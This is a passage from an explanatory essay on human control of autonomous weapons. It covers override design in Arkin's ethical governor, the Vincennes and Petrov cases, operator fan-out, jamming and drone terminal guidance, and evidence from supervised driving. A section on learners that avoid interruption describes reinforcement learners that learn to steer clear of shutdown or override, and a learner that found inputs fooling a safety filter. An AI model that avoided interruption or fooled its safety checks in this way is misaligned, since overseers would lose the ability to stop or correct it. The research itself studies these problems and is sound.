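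*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) works out who could lift a robot's block on firing. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that a "negative override" resembles a big red button marked "don't shoot", while a "positive override" is for when the robot reports that it can't engage and the operator insists that it can.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
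|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | Off | Weapon can't fire |
| Don't fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | Weapon can't fire |

One operator can use the console to make the system hold fire, without first explaining why. Overriding the governor to fire takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. They must send separate validated messages in the right order, and neither message may come from the launching platform. The screen lists each prohibition the shot would break and the reasoning behind it, and the operator must tick them off one at a time. The system then logs the override and notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect operators to think harder if they know these notices will be sent. They don't generally recommend overrides that permit firing, and suggest it may be wise to leave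 them out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

The table describes an exclusive-or, in which the override reverses whatever the governor has set. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator sees a child near the target and presses override to stop the shot, just as the software detects the child and withdraws its permission. The override would change "don't fire" back to "fire". The two-person rule should catch this, but a stop button that always prevents firing would be simpler. Elsewhere in the paper, Arkin and colleagues do describe the emergency stop as setting the permission to false.

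The firing procedure also makes it hard to separate permission for one attack from a lasting change to the robot's limits, because the operator gets permission by removing constraints. If the rule about cemeteries stays off afterwards, the robot can attack the next funeral too. An override of this kind should expire after one engagement.

Before a mission, the operator has to accept each obligation individually and type their name to take responsibility. An investigator would then know who authorised what, but not whether the operator understood it, because a person in a hurry can tick a list of constraints as automatically as they accept red boxes. In the small published test, an experimenter posed as a new user in two scenarios, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test didn't cover overrides during a mission or measure whether the advice improved decisions.

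Arkin and colleagues advised against using opaque machine learning in the governor, so that people could inspect its rules. Those rules protect a cemetery only if the robot's classifier recognises it, and the same is true of a commander's intent written into software.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official record contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as civilian. In an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew acted on an understanding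 of the situation that contradicted the system's measurements, but they didn't override advice to hold fire.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. Intelligence had warned of an attack around that weekend, and Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved to the same airfield. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

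Early on, the crew mislabelled the airliner an F-14 after the ship picked up a military code from a transponder, a device that answers radar challenges with a coded signal. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the code came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator's equipment didn't follow a moving target automatically, so someone had to manually shift the range it was listening to. A sailor checked the published flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

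The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, although it was above 13,000 feet and climbing. The captain ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Three others on watch agreed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigation couldn't determine whether they had reached that conclusion independently. It never reconciled their belief with the recorded data.

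One explanation, from Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, is that the captain asked about the aircraft by its old track number, which the computer had since given to a US Navy jet that really was descending. If so, he got an accurate answer about the wrong plane. The source is a small airport's website, so the claim needs better support, but it describes a plausible display fault, which people could fix without changing how much anyone trusts machines.

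The chairman doubted that a correct altitude would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was still close enough to attack, was flying straight at the ship and hadn't answered warnings. He was judging his own service's conduct, but his point is reasonable. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* notes that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly.

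A two-person rule like Arkin's would have helped the Vincennes only if the second person had looked at the altitude for themselves.

### The Soviet warning of 1983

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer showed American missiles approaching. According to Jensen and Sharp's article for the Lieber Institute, the computer rated the data as highly reliable, and Petrov could lawfully have reported an attack. He correctly decided that the warning was false. He later said he had thought a real first strike would involve far more than the handful of missiles on the screen.

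Petrov's disagreement with the computer was useful because he had a reason that was not in its data. The odds also favored a false alarm, and anyone who believed an attack was very unlikely had grounds to doubt the warning. As an invented example, suppose that a real attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given night, and that the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Only about 1% of its warnings would be real, whatever reliability the screen displayed.

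Jensen and Sharp credit Petrov's decision with averting nuclear war. That may be right, but he couldn't launch anything himself. He would have passed a report up the chain of command, and his superiors might have doubted it too.

Neither case shows how often people should overrule machines. The cases are famous because one ended in a massacre and the other could have ended in a nuclear war. An officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same decision as Petrov that night, but would also have dismissed a warning of a real attack. Likewise, if the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14, people might now praise the captain for the same reasoning. To learn whether disagreement helps, an army would need to check every case where an operator and a machine disagreed, including the many with unremarkable outcomes, and the cases where they agreed and were both wrong.

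### Controls, and a safe place to stop

An operator can't sensibly replace the machine's next step without knowing what it is. A red box shows what the model has identified, but the operator also needs to see where the gun is about to point and when it will fire. After visiting a reconstruction of the Vincennes incident, the chairman recommended separating vital information from the rest and showing it on the large display, so that the captain wouldn't have to look back and forth between screens. He also wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, because the crew had altitude readings but had to work out the trend from them during a gun battle.

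The controls have to work while the machine is moving. Suppose the checkpoint robot is turning its gun toward the pickup when the operator grabs the aiming stick. If the software keeps sending its own commands, the gun may jerk between two targets. If the software hands over control at once but keeps the trigger active, the operator may spray the road with gunfire. It would be better for the software to stop firing, hold the gun still, show that the operator has control, and only then follow the stick. Jensen and Sharp argue that states should build "reentry" pathways into autonomous weapons for this purpose, but they don't specify how to engineer them.

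The machine also needs a *safe state*, a condition that it can enter quickly and stay in without causing harm. A good safe state for the checkpoint robot is to lock its gun and stop its tracks. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might circle or fly home, but either can fail if fuel is low or the enemy is close. Locking the checkpoint robot's gun makes it safe for the people in front of it, but the soldiers behind it may need its protection.

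After launch there may be no safe state. A missile flying at 800 metres a second reaches a target 16 kilometres away in 20 seconds. If an operator takes 13 seconds to get a stop command through, as in the earlier checkpoint example, the missile has already flown 10.4 kilometres. If the command destroys the missile, the pieces land on whatever lies below and ahead. Disarming the warhead leaves a heavy object travelling at the same speed. Steering the missile away works only if there is empty ground or sea within reach and enough time to turn. Aborting an interceptor may also leave no time for a second shot if the incoming missile is real.

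Before launch, planners can choose empty places along the route where the operator could divert the weapon, and work out the last moment at which it could reach each one. After the last of these moments, the operator can use the abort button only to choose between harms. On the Vincennes, a useful override had to come before the launch, and the captain was fast approaching what the chairman called "a point of no return" with his missiles when the wrong altitude reports began.

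Crews have to practise disagreeing with the machine. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the Vincennes crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of battle, which no exercise fully reproduces. In exercises, an army can insert false markings and make crews recover the robot after they have taken control. Exercises should also include hostile vehicles that the model leaves unmarked, because crews who practise only stopping the gun won't learn when to fire against the model's advice.

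### What corrections teach a model

Each override marks a case where a person thought the model was wrong, which could make it useful training data. But an army often learns the truth only about the targets it attacked, so it may never find out whether a person was right to reject a recommended attack.

Suppose the careful operator from the earlier example approves 27 of the 68 flagged vehicles in a month, and soldiers inspect only the vehicles that the robot fired on. They find about 17 hostile vehicles and 10 harmless ones, so the model appears to be right 64% of the time, when its real rate is 28%. The results omit the 39 harmless vehicles that the operator saved and the two attackers that the operator let through. If engineers retrain the model only on inspected vehicles, they leave out most of its false flags because the operator caught them.

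Engineers could instead treat every approval as proof that a vehicle was hostile and every refusal as proof that it was harmless. The model then learns to imitate the operator. The lax operator approves about 17 hostile vehicles and 39 harmless ones, so about 70% of the "hostile" examples would be wrong. If that operator is more likely to judge white pickups hostile, the new model will be too. The model and the operator will also disagree less often, which engineers could mistake for progress even if more farmers die.

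Excluding the overridden cases doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining cases are not typical. It is better to establish the truth about a random sample of all vehicles, flagged or not, without relying on the operator's decision. Soldiers at the barrier can do this by searching some of the cars. This is much harder for air strikes, because nobody inspects a building that the air force decided not to bomb.

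### Learners that avoid interruption

Corrections can have another effect on software that learns by *reinforcement*, which means trying actions and adjusting to get more numerical reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether such software would learn to avoid the person who interrupts it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent walking, outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes. It can learn this without any concept of a person or an off switch.

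Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption temporarily replace the robot's choice of action with a fixed fallback policy, such as stopping all movement. They called a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as well as it could if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the learner updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward it expects from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, two standard algorithms move that estimate toward different targets:

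Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Here r is the reward just received, γ is a discount below 1, and s′ is the new situation. Q-learning uses the best next action available, even if a person forced a different one, so the interruption doesn't affect the update. Sarsa uses the forced action, so the interruption lowers its estimate of the actions that led there. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They left open whether methods that search directly for a policy with high reward can be made safely interruptible too.

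The proofs assume that the learner explores every situation indefinitely, which no armed robot could do. They also concern software that chooses actions for reward, whereas a classifier that only labels vehicles has no way to avoid a stop button.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the question to several agents that learn at once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested it with an off switch in a small simulated world, and added that a learner could also seek interruption if it expected to lose reward by continuing. In those tests, Q-learning ignored the interruptions, while Sarsa adapted to them. Researchers suspected that the result depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is actually following, as Sarsa does.

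Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails, since one version of Sarsa ends up matching Q-learning. How an algorithm responds to overrides depends on the quantity it optimises. Methods that keep whatever policy earns the most reward, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to steer toward situations where nobody overrides them and an incentive to choose actions that don't trigger an override. Ordinary Sarsa, if it settles on a policy, has only the first incentive.

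In a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a learner found inputs that fooled a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions. An army could get the same result if it trained a robot's planner to score hits while a governor that relied on a learned classifier blocked forbidden strikes. The planner might learn to choose camera angles from which the classifier misses a cemetery.

An algorithm that ignores overrides avoids this problem but learns nothing from them. If an operator stops the robot from firing on a farmer, the robot may propose the same shot again. Engineers would have to add the farmer to the training examples separately, after someone has confirmed who he was. Langlois and Everitt point out that a robot trained this way also won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because the algorithm treats a broken motor like an operator's override and plans as if every action will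 go through.

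## One operator with many robots, and robots out of contact

The checkpoint operator in these examples has had one robot to watch. Armies would like one person to direct many, because the cost of robots is falling and the cost of soldiers is not. The operator then has to divide their attention among the robots, and each robot depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam.

### How many robots one person can direct

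A common estimate of the limit is *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two times:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore it to that level. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5, because the operator has time for four others while one robot works alone.

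Those five robots leave the operator no spare time, since five 15-second turns fill the 75-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the limit would be three robots.

Robots also don't take turns needing help. One may have to wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 15 seconds before it gets its 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/(15 + 15) + 1, which is also three. Waiting time depends on the number of robots, so designers can't get it from a robot's specifications and have to measure it with people at the controls.

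In their simulation, 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They worked in four groups of three, and each group used a different version of the planning software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself when the rules of engagement allowed it, after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto. When the mission plan kept changing, the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36% in that version and by up to 67% in the others.

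Queues caused only a small part of the waiting. In the busier sessions, 72% of it came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. They forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Operators whose software suggested schedule changes focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and they measure how long drones waited, not whether operators vetoed the right shots.

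Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found another reason to distrust the simple formula. Neglect time conflates how long a robot can work alone with how long the operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots people manage in practice. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one operator could manage.

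### Why fan-out is too generous for decisions to fire

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time with navigation, where performance can be measured by how fast a robot approaches its goal. By that measure, a robot driving quickly toward the wrong pickup needs no attention. They acknowledge this problem with the example of a robot that approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end. The robot can recover from that mistake by backing out, which isn't possible after it has fired a weapon.

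Delay is also more serious with a supervised weapon, because it fires if the operator does not veto in time. A robot stuck behind a rock loses only a little time while it waits for the operator.

Suppose each robot announces a target once every ten minutes on average, at random moments, and the operator takes 12 seconds to respond, as in the earlier veto example. The fan-out is 50 robots. With only 10 robots, one announcement in five comes while the operator is still dealing with another. If the veto window is 20 seconds and the radio takes 1 second, the operator has 7 seconds to spare, and about one announcement in ten waits longer than that. With 25 robots, half the fan-out, about one in three waits longer than 7 seconds.

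These invented figures make the operator's job look easier than it would be, because they assume that every response takes exactly 12 seconds and that targets appear independently of one another. A convoy that drives past six robots produces six announcements almost at once.

Software that searches video for targets creates the same problem, even without robots. According to *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people still validate the targets. At that maximum rate, they would have to validate about one every 50 seconds, day and night. Many people can share the work, but then the software reduces the army's staffing needs by less than it seems to.

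### A hundred robots in a mock town

The best evidence on large groups of robots comes from OFFSET, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its teams sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots through mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's commanders during the final exercise in November 2021 and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

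On the main days of data collection, one commander directed 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Two commanders jointly directed the largest swarm, which had 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones.

The commander viewed a model of the town through a virtual reality headset. The commander loaded a plan written beforehand, started each phase when conditions seemed right, and assigned extra tasks such as surveying a building. The commander could choose the vehicles for a task or let the software pick suitable ones nearby, and could stop a vehicle or call it back. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

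Printed tags on walls and boxes represented civilians, enemies and bombs. A vehicle read each tag and looked it up in a table, which triggered the response, if any. The exercise therefore left out the hardest part of a decision to fire, which is working out from unclear video whether someone is a civilian.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and from the noise in the room. The estimate reached the overload level in 3.2% of 12,181 readings, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. They also write that it crossed the threshold "frequently", which suggests many short peaks. The percentage doesn't show what was happening during those peaks. Half an hour of overload is tolerable while batteries are charging, but not if it comes whenever ten vehicles report enemies at once.

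The measurements also have gaps. The researchers could not track the commander's eyes with the headset on, so they estimated the visual part of the workload, probably an important one in virtual reality, from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and they filled in random values around the average. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Ordinary soldiers might do worse, though they would presumably also get a more finished system.

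The single operator had help from team members who swapped batteries, watched for accidents and repaired communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles. The commander followed events on the screen without directly commanding the swarm, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and an engineer monitored the network and the health of individual robots.

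In another DARPA contest, a single supervisor worked with robots exploring underground. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that the designers had planned for very little human involvement, but in the first field deployment the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. Catching these mistakes was valuable, but the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew.

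Trials in 2026 have mostly tested coordination. Dstl reported in September that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with an eight-drone swarm intended for tasks such as reconnaissance. Mediafax's *Noul război* describes a British, American and Australian trial in June in which up to six drones took off at once to scan chosen areas. Swarm Aero (2026), an American company, says that at a US Navy experiment its software let one operator command seven types of air and sea craft, and that all three live shots hit. Three shots are very few, the announcement contains no data on the operator's workload, and a hit doesn't show whether the operator would have caught a wrong target.

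Drone operations at the front in Ukraine still require far more people than one per hundred robots. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, it takes three to six people to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by its onboard camera. The crew includes a pilot, someone watching the sensors, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

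### What jamming, distance and terrain do to control

A jammer covers the operator's signal with noise, distance weakens it, and hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block it. Over flat ground, an antenna 10 metres high has a radio line of sight of about 54 kilometres to a drone flying at 100 metres, but only about 22 kilometres once the drone descends to 5 metres. A drone therefore tends to lose contact just as it dives at its target. Even in the OFFSET towns, vehicles sometimes lost contact because the network needed a clear line to its base station.

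Under in-the-loop approval, a robot that loses its link can't fire because it can't get permission. The army loses the use of the weapon, which gives the enemy good reason to buy more jammers. Under on-the-loop supervision, a robot that loses its link keeps going, but the operator can no longer veto its actions, so it is operating out of the loop even though nobody has switched its mode.

Engineers can prevent this by having the operator's station send a signal every second and making the robot hold fire if several signals in a row don't arrive. But an enemy can then stop the robot from firing by jamming the signal, just as it can when the robot needs approval to fire. A partial failure may be worse than a complete one, because if the video freezes while the command link still works, the operator can approve a shot at a road that looked empty ten seconds ago.

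DARPA's CODE program was an earlier effort to let one person direct a group of aircraft. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, counts three points of human control in CODE: drawing the area to search, confirming each target and accepting the plan of attack. The program's trials included flights with communications offline and no satellite navigation, according to *GURU* (2026). An aircraft that loses contact before it finds a target still has the search area on board, but nobody can confirm the target or accept the plan.

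Armies can make the link harder to break. A drone can unwind a fibre-optic cable behind it, which radio jammers cannot affect, or receive commands through another drone. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* reports a claim by the American company Shield AI that in a test in Oklahoma one of its aircraft relayed new tasks to attack drones when jamming disrupted their direct signal from the ground. In the same test, the software redistributed targets among the drones without human involvement. A relay makes it possible for an operator to intervene, but the army must still assign someone to do so.

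### Terminal guidance on Ukrainian strike drones

Ukrainian crews also counter jamming with *terminal guidance*, in which software steers the drone through the last part of its attack so that it can hit a target after the pilot has lost contact. Designs vary, but the basic sequence and the human control that remains at each step are as follows.

| Step | Accept | Veto | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
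| The pilot flies by video and looks for a target | Nothing to accept yet | The pilot can turn away | Full control |
| The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and locks on | The pilot commits to this target | Available | Available |
| The software follows the marked image and steers, with the link working | Already given | Available if the design lets the pilot break off | Available if the pilot can take back the controls |
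| Jamming or low altitude cuts the link | Still in force, but nobody can renew or withdraw it | Gone | Gone |
| The drone hits something | Still in force | Gone | Gone |

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that where jamming cuts the link, the human role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover 400 metres. In that time, people could walk out of a house toward the truck it has locked onto, and the pilot couldn't see them or call the drone off.

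The software may also lose the target. It follows a patch of the image from frame to frame, and smoke, trees or a similar truck crossing in front can interrupt the tracking. If the drone then abandons the attack or flies to the target's last known position, the pilot's choice still determines where it goes, but if it searches for another truck, the software has selected a new target. A small change in the code can therefore change a drone's class under US policy from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

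Carey calls the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead" in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's article describes full autonomy as rare there, with software mostly handling terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance rather than choosing targets. Both are opinion pieces, but they conflict less than they seem to, because a pilot who locks on has approved a particular target, and jamming then removes the chance to change that decision.

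Ukraine's Octopus interceptor goes further. It can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. Its targets carry no crew and are on their way to attack, so holding fire can easily lead to more deaths than a mistaken shot, at least when no friendly aircraft are nearby.

### How autonomous is Russia's V2U?

The claims about Russia's V2U attack drone are stronger than the evidence given for them. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds and identifies a target and chooses how to strike it. It says Russia "has come closest" with its "fully autonomous V2U drone", but later in the same article it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

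These statements are hard to reconcile unless "fully autonomous" means less than "end-to-end". A drone might, for example, find and attack a truck without help after a person has planned its route. The article doesn't make that distinction, and it contains no technical evidence about how the V2U selects targets.

Watching a strike wouldn't show whether the drone chose its own target. If a drone with no radio link hits a truck, a pilot may have locked on before losing contact, someone may have loaded the coordinates of a parked vehicle, or the software may have found the truck by itself. Investigators who recovered the drone's computer could look for a trained model and for code that lets the drone choose among the objects it recognises. To learn how often Russian crews use that ability, they would also need flight logs or testimony from the crews. The V2U may well choose targets by itself,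 but CSIS asserts this without demonstrating it.

### What a robot can do after losing contact

According to CSIS, most drones that lose their link currently fall out of the sky or drift off course. To avoid this, an army has to decide before launch what a robot will do if it loses its link.

A robot that loses contact can return, which is usually the safest choice for civilians. But it has to find its way without satellite navigation, may lead the enemy to its crew, and arrives with a live warhead. It can also hold its position and wait for the link to come back. A ground robot with its gun locked can do that for hours, but the OFFSET aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Groups cope somewhat better with short breaks. Mediafax reports Lockheed Martin's claim that a swarm of its defensive drones kept formation when some of them temporarily lost their connection.

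The robot can also go on to attack the target a person approved. Davidovic's example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can continue to its target if it loses the connection in the last moments before an attack. An approval becomes less reliable over time, at a rate that depends on the target. A pickup driving at 15 metres a second is 900 metres away after a minute. A bridge will still be there in an hour, but a bus may be on it by then. It would make sense to give each approval an expiry time, perhaps a few seconds for a vehicle in traffic and much longer for an isolated bunker, after which the robot returns or holds.

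Finally, the robot can select a new target, as Israel's radar-seeking Harpy is designed to do. Whether it attacks the right target then depends on its classifier and the limits the crew loaded before launch.

### Limits of area, time and target type

Carey proposes making those limits the main form of control. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells on a map and give each one a ceiling on autonomy for a fixed period. On a single flight, a drone might have to hold fire or get human approval over a village, but be allowed to attack certain kinds of target by itself over an empty stretch of enemy ground. The drone would change its own settings whenever it entered a new cell, and would return to the most restrictive mode when a permission expired.

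A drone can apply limits on area and time without a live link, because it carries the map and the clock. These limits also don't depend on the classifier recognising anything, so they still work when dust or disguise causes it to make mistakes. A limit on target type is weaker in this respect because it depends on the classifier.

The choice of area also affects what share of the classifier's flags are right. At the checkpoint, where 2% of vehicles are hostile, only 28% of its flags are right. In an area where half the vehicles are hostile, 95% would be. A well-chosen boundary can therefore improve accuracy more than a careful operator does at the checkpoint. But if families start to flee through that area and the hostile share falls to 10%, only 68% of the flags would be right, and a drone without a link cannot receive a new map.

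Navigation errors shrink the usable area. Without satellite signals, a drone estimates its position from its own motion, and the error grows as it flies. If the error is 1% of the distance flown, it reaches 200 metres after 20 kilometres. The drone then has to stay 200 metres inside every boundary, which leaves 36% of a cell one kilometre square. Carey accepts that this error is a problem and would bar a drone from attacking by itself in any cell where its position is too uncertain.

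A test in Sweden in January 2026 combined limits of this kind with live supervision. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone ranked possible targets and struck one by itself, within an area and other settings that people had chosen. The test is evidence that a drone can attack inside a human-drawn boundary, but because the link stayed up and a pilot stood by, it doesn't show how well the boundary would work as the only safeguard.

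Even if advance limits satisfy the law, they can't fully replace a live veto. An operator with a veto can respond to something nobody expected, such as soldiers coming out of a trench with their hands up. A shorter time limit makes such surprises less common, but a drone that needs 40 minutes to reach its area can't use a map that expires after 30.

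## What supervised driver assistance shows, and how far it applies to weapons

Supervised driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates a car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Millions of people drive this way, and investigators, regulators and insurers keep records of what goes wrong. No army has published comparable records about people who supervise weapons, so writers on military autonomy often use evidence from cars.

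### Approval and supervision in the same car

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person is still the driver. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and alerts the person to take over when those conditions end. Level 4 needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4.

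These levels classify cars by who is driving, while Sheridan and Verplank's scale applies to a single decision, so one Level 2 car can have several kinds of control. Some cars propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, which is in-the-loop approval. Others change lanes unless the driver intervenes, which is on-the-loop supervision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, prefers in-the-loop approval. Its *Partial automation safeguards* says a system can earn the top safeguard rating only if the driver must start or confirm every lane change. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes a survey in which drivers also overwhelmingly preferred to trigger lane changes themselves.

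Automatic steering makes too many small corrections every second for a driver to approve each one, so the driver can only supervise. A decision to fire, like a lane change, is a single event with a clear beginning, yet comparisons with weapons nearly always use steering. The institute's rule on lane changes therefore lends some support to using approval wherever there is time for it.

Overrides also differ between cars. In tests described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a gentle turn of the wheel made Tesla and General Motors systems stop steering, while Ford and Nissan systems kept helping as the driver adjusted the car's position in the lane. Drivers can also switch off automatic steering by accident, and US regulators who reviewed Autopilot crashes counted 111 in which a car left the road after this happened. Shared steering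 is a poor model for a gun, though, because a compromise between driver and software keeps a car in its lane, but a compromise over where to aim could leave a gun pointing at a bystander.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers usually measure *takeover time* in a driving simulator. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, an alarm sounds, and the researchers time the first useful movement of the wheel or pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower with a phone in their hand, with their eyes on another task, or when the only warning was visual. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. For a weapon,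 the veto window therefore has to grow by more than the average delay does.

In *“Take over!”*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned inattentive drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached a blocked lane. Drivers given 5 seconds decided faster but generally made worse decisions. The checkpoint operator who meets a deadline by skipping the time needed to understand the target also gives up decision quality for speed.

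Drivers also take longer to regain stable control than to touch the controls. In Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers asked to resume control when there was no emergency took roughly 2 to 26 seconds. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. The 35 to 40 second delay matters for an operator who has to take over the gun and aim it, but not for one who only has to press stop.

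Nearly all these measurements start timing when an alarm goes off. A Level 2 driver often gets no alarm, because a system that fails to recognise a stopped truck will not warn the driver about it. The driver then has to notice the mistake without help, so the laboratory times are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how long drivers take on the road.

Even a driver's minimum response time can be too long. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at nearly 75 miles an hour hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a Texas highway at night. At that speed, a car covers 33.5 metres a second and needs roughly 80 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who recognised the obstacle 150 metres away would have about 2 seconds to start braking. The driver would have slightly longer to swerve if the next lane was empty.

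### Where drivers look

*Naturalistic* studies use cameras in cars to record ordinary trips. In a month-long field trial by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers. Ten of them got a Volvo that kept itself in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on as when they drove manually. The group was small, but the change over time matters because a test on the first day would have missed it.

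Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off. The drivers looked at the road less, and down or at the central screen more, before the switch than after it. Drivers choose when to use Autopilot, and probably use it on easy stretches where anyone might look away, so the automation may not explain the whole difference.

The best evidence on the other side, also from MIT, is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), which followed 21 Teslas for about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of them with Autopilot on. The study reviewed about 19,000 occasions when drivers took back control, including more than 8,000 in situations the researchers considered tricky, and found that drivers generally stayed alert enough to respond. But the owners were early enthusiasts who knew they were being filmed. That version of Autopilot also needed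 correction often, which may be what kept them alert.

The study doesn't contradict the others if attention depends on how often a system fails. IIHS president David Harkey argues in the institute's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that drivers find it harder to stay focused as automation gets more reliable. If he is right, staying focused could be harder in the supervised cars of 2026 than in those of 2019, even though the newer cars make fewer mistakes.

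### Crashes with a supervisor on board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can't order recalls, examined the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In May 2016, a Tesla drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting him go so long without paying attention to driving.

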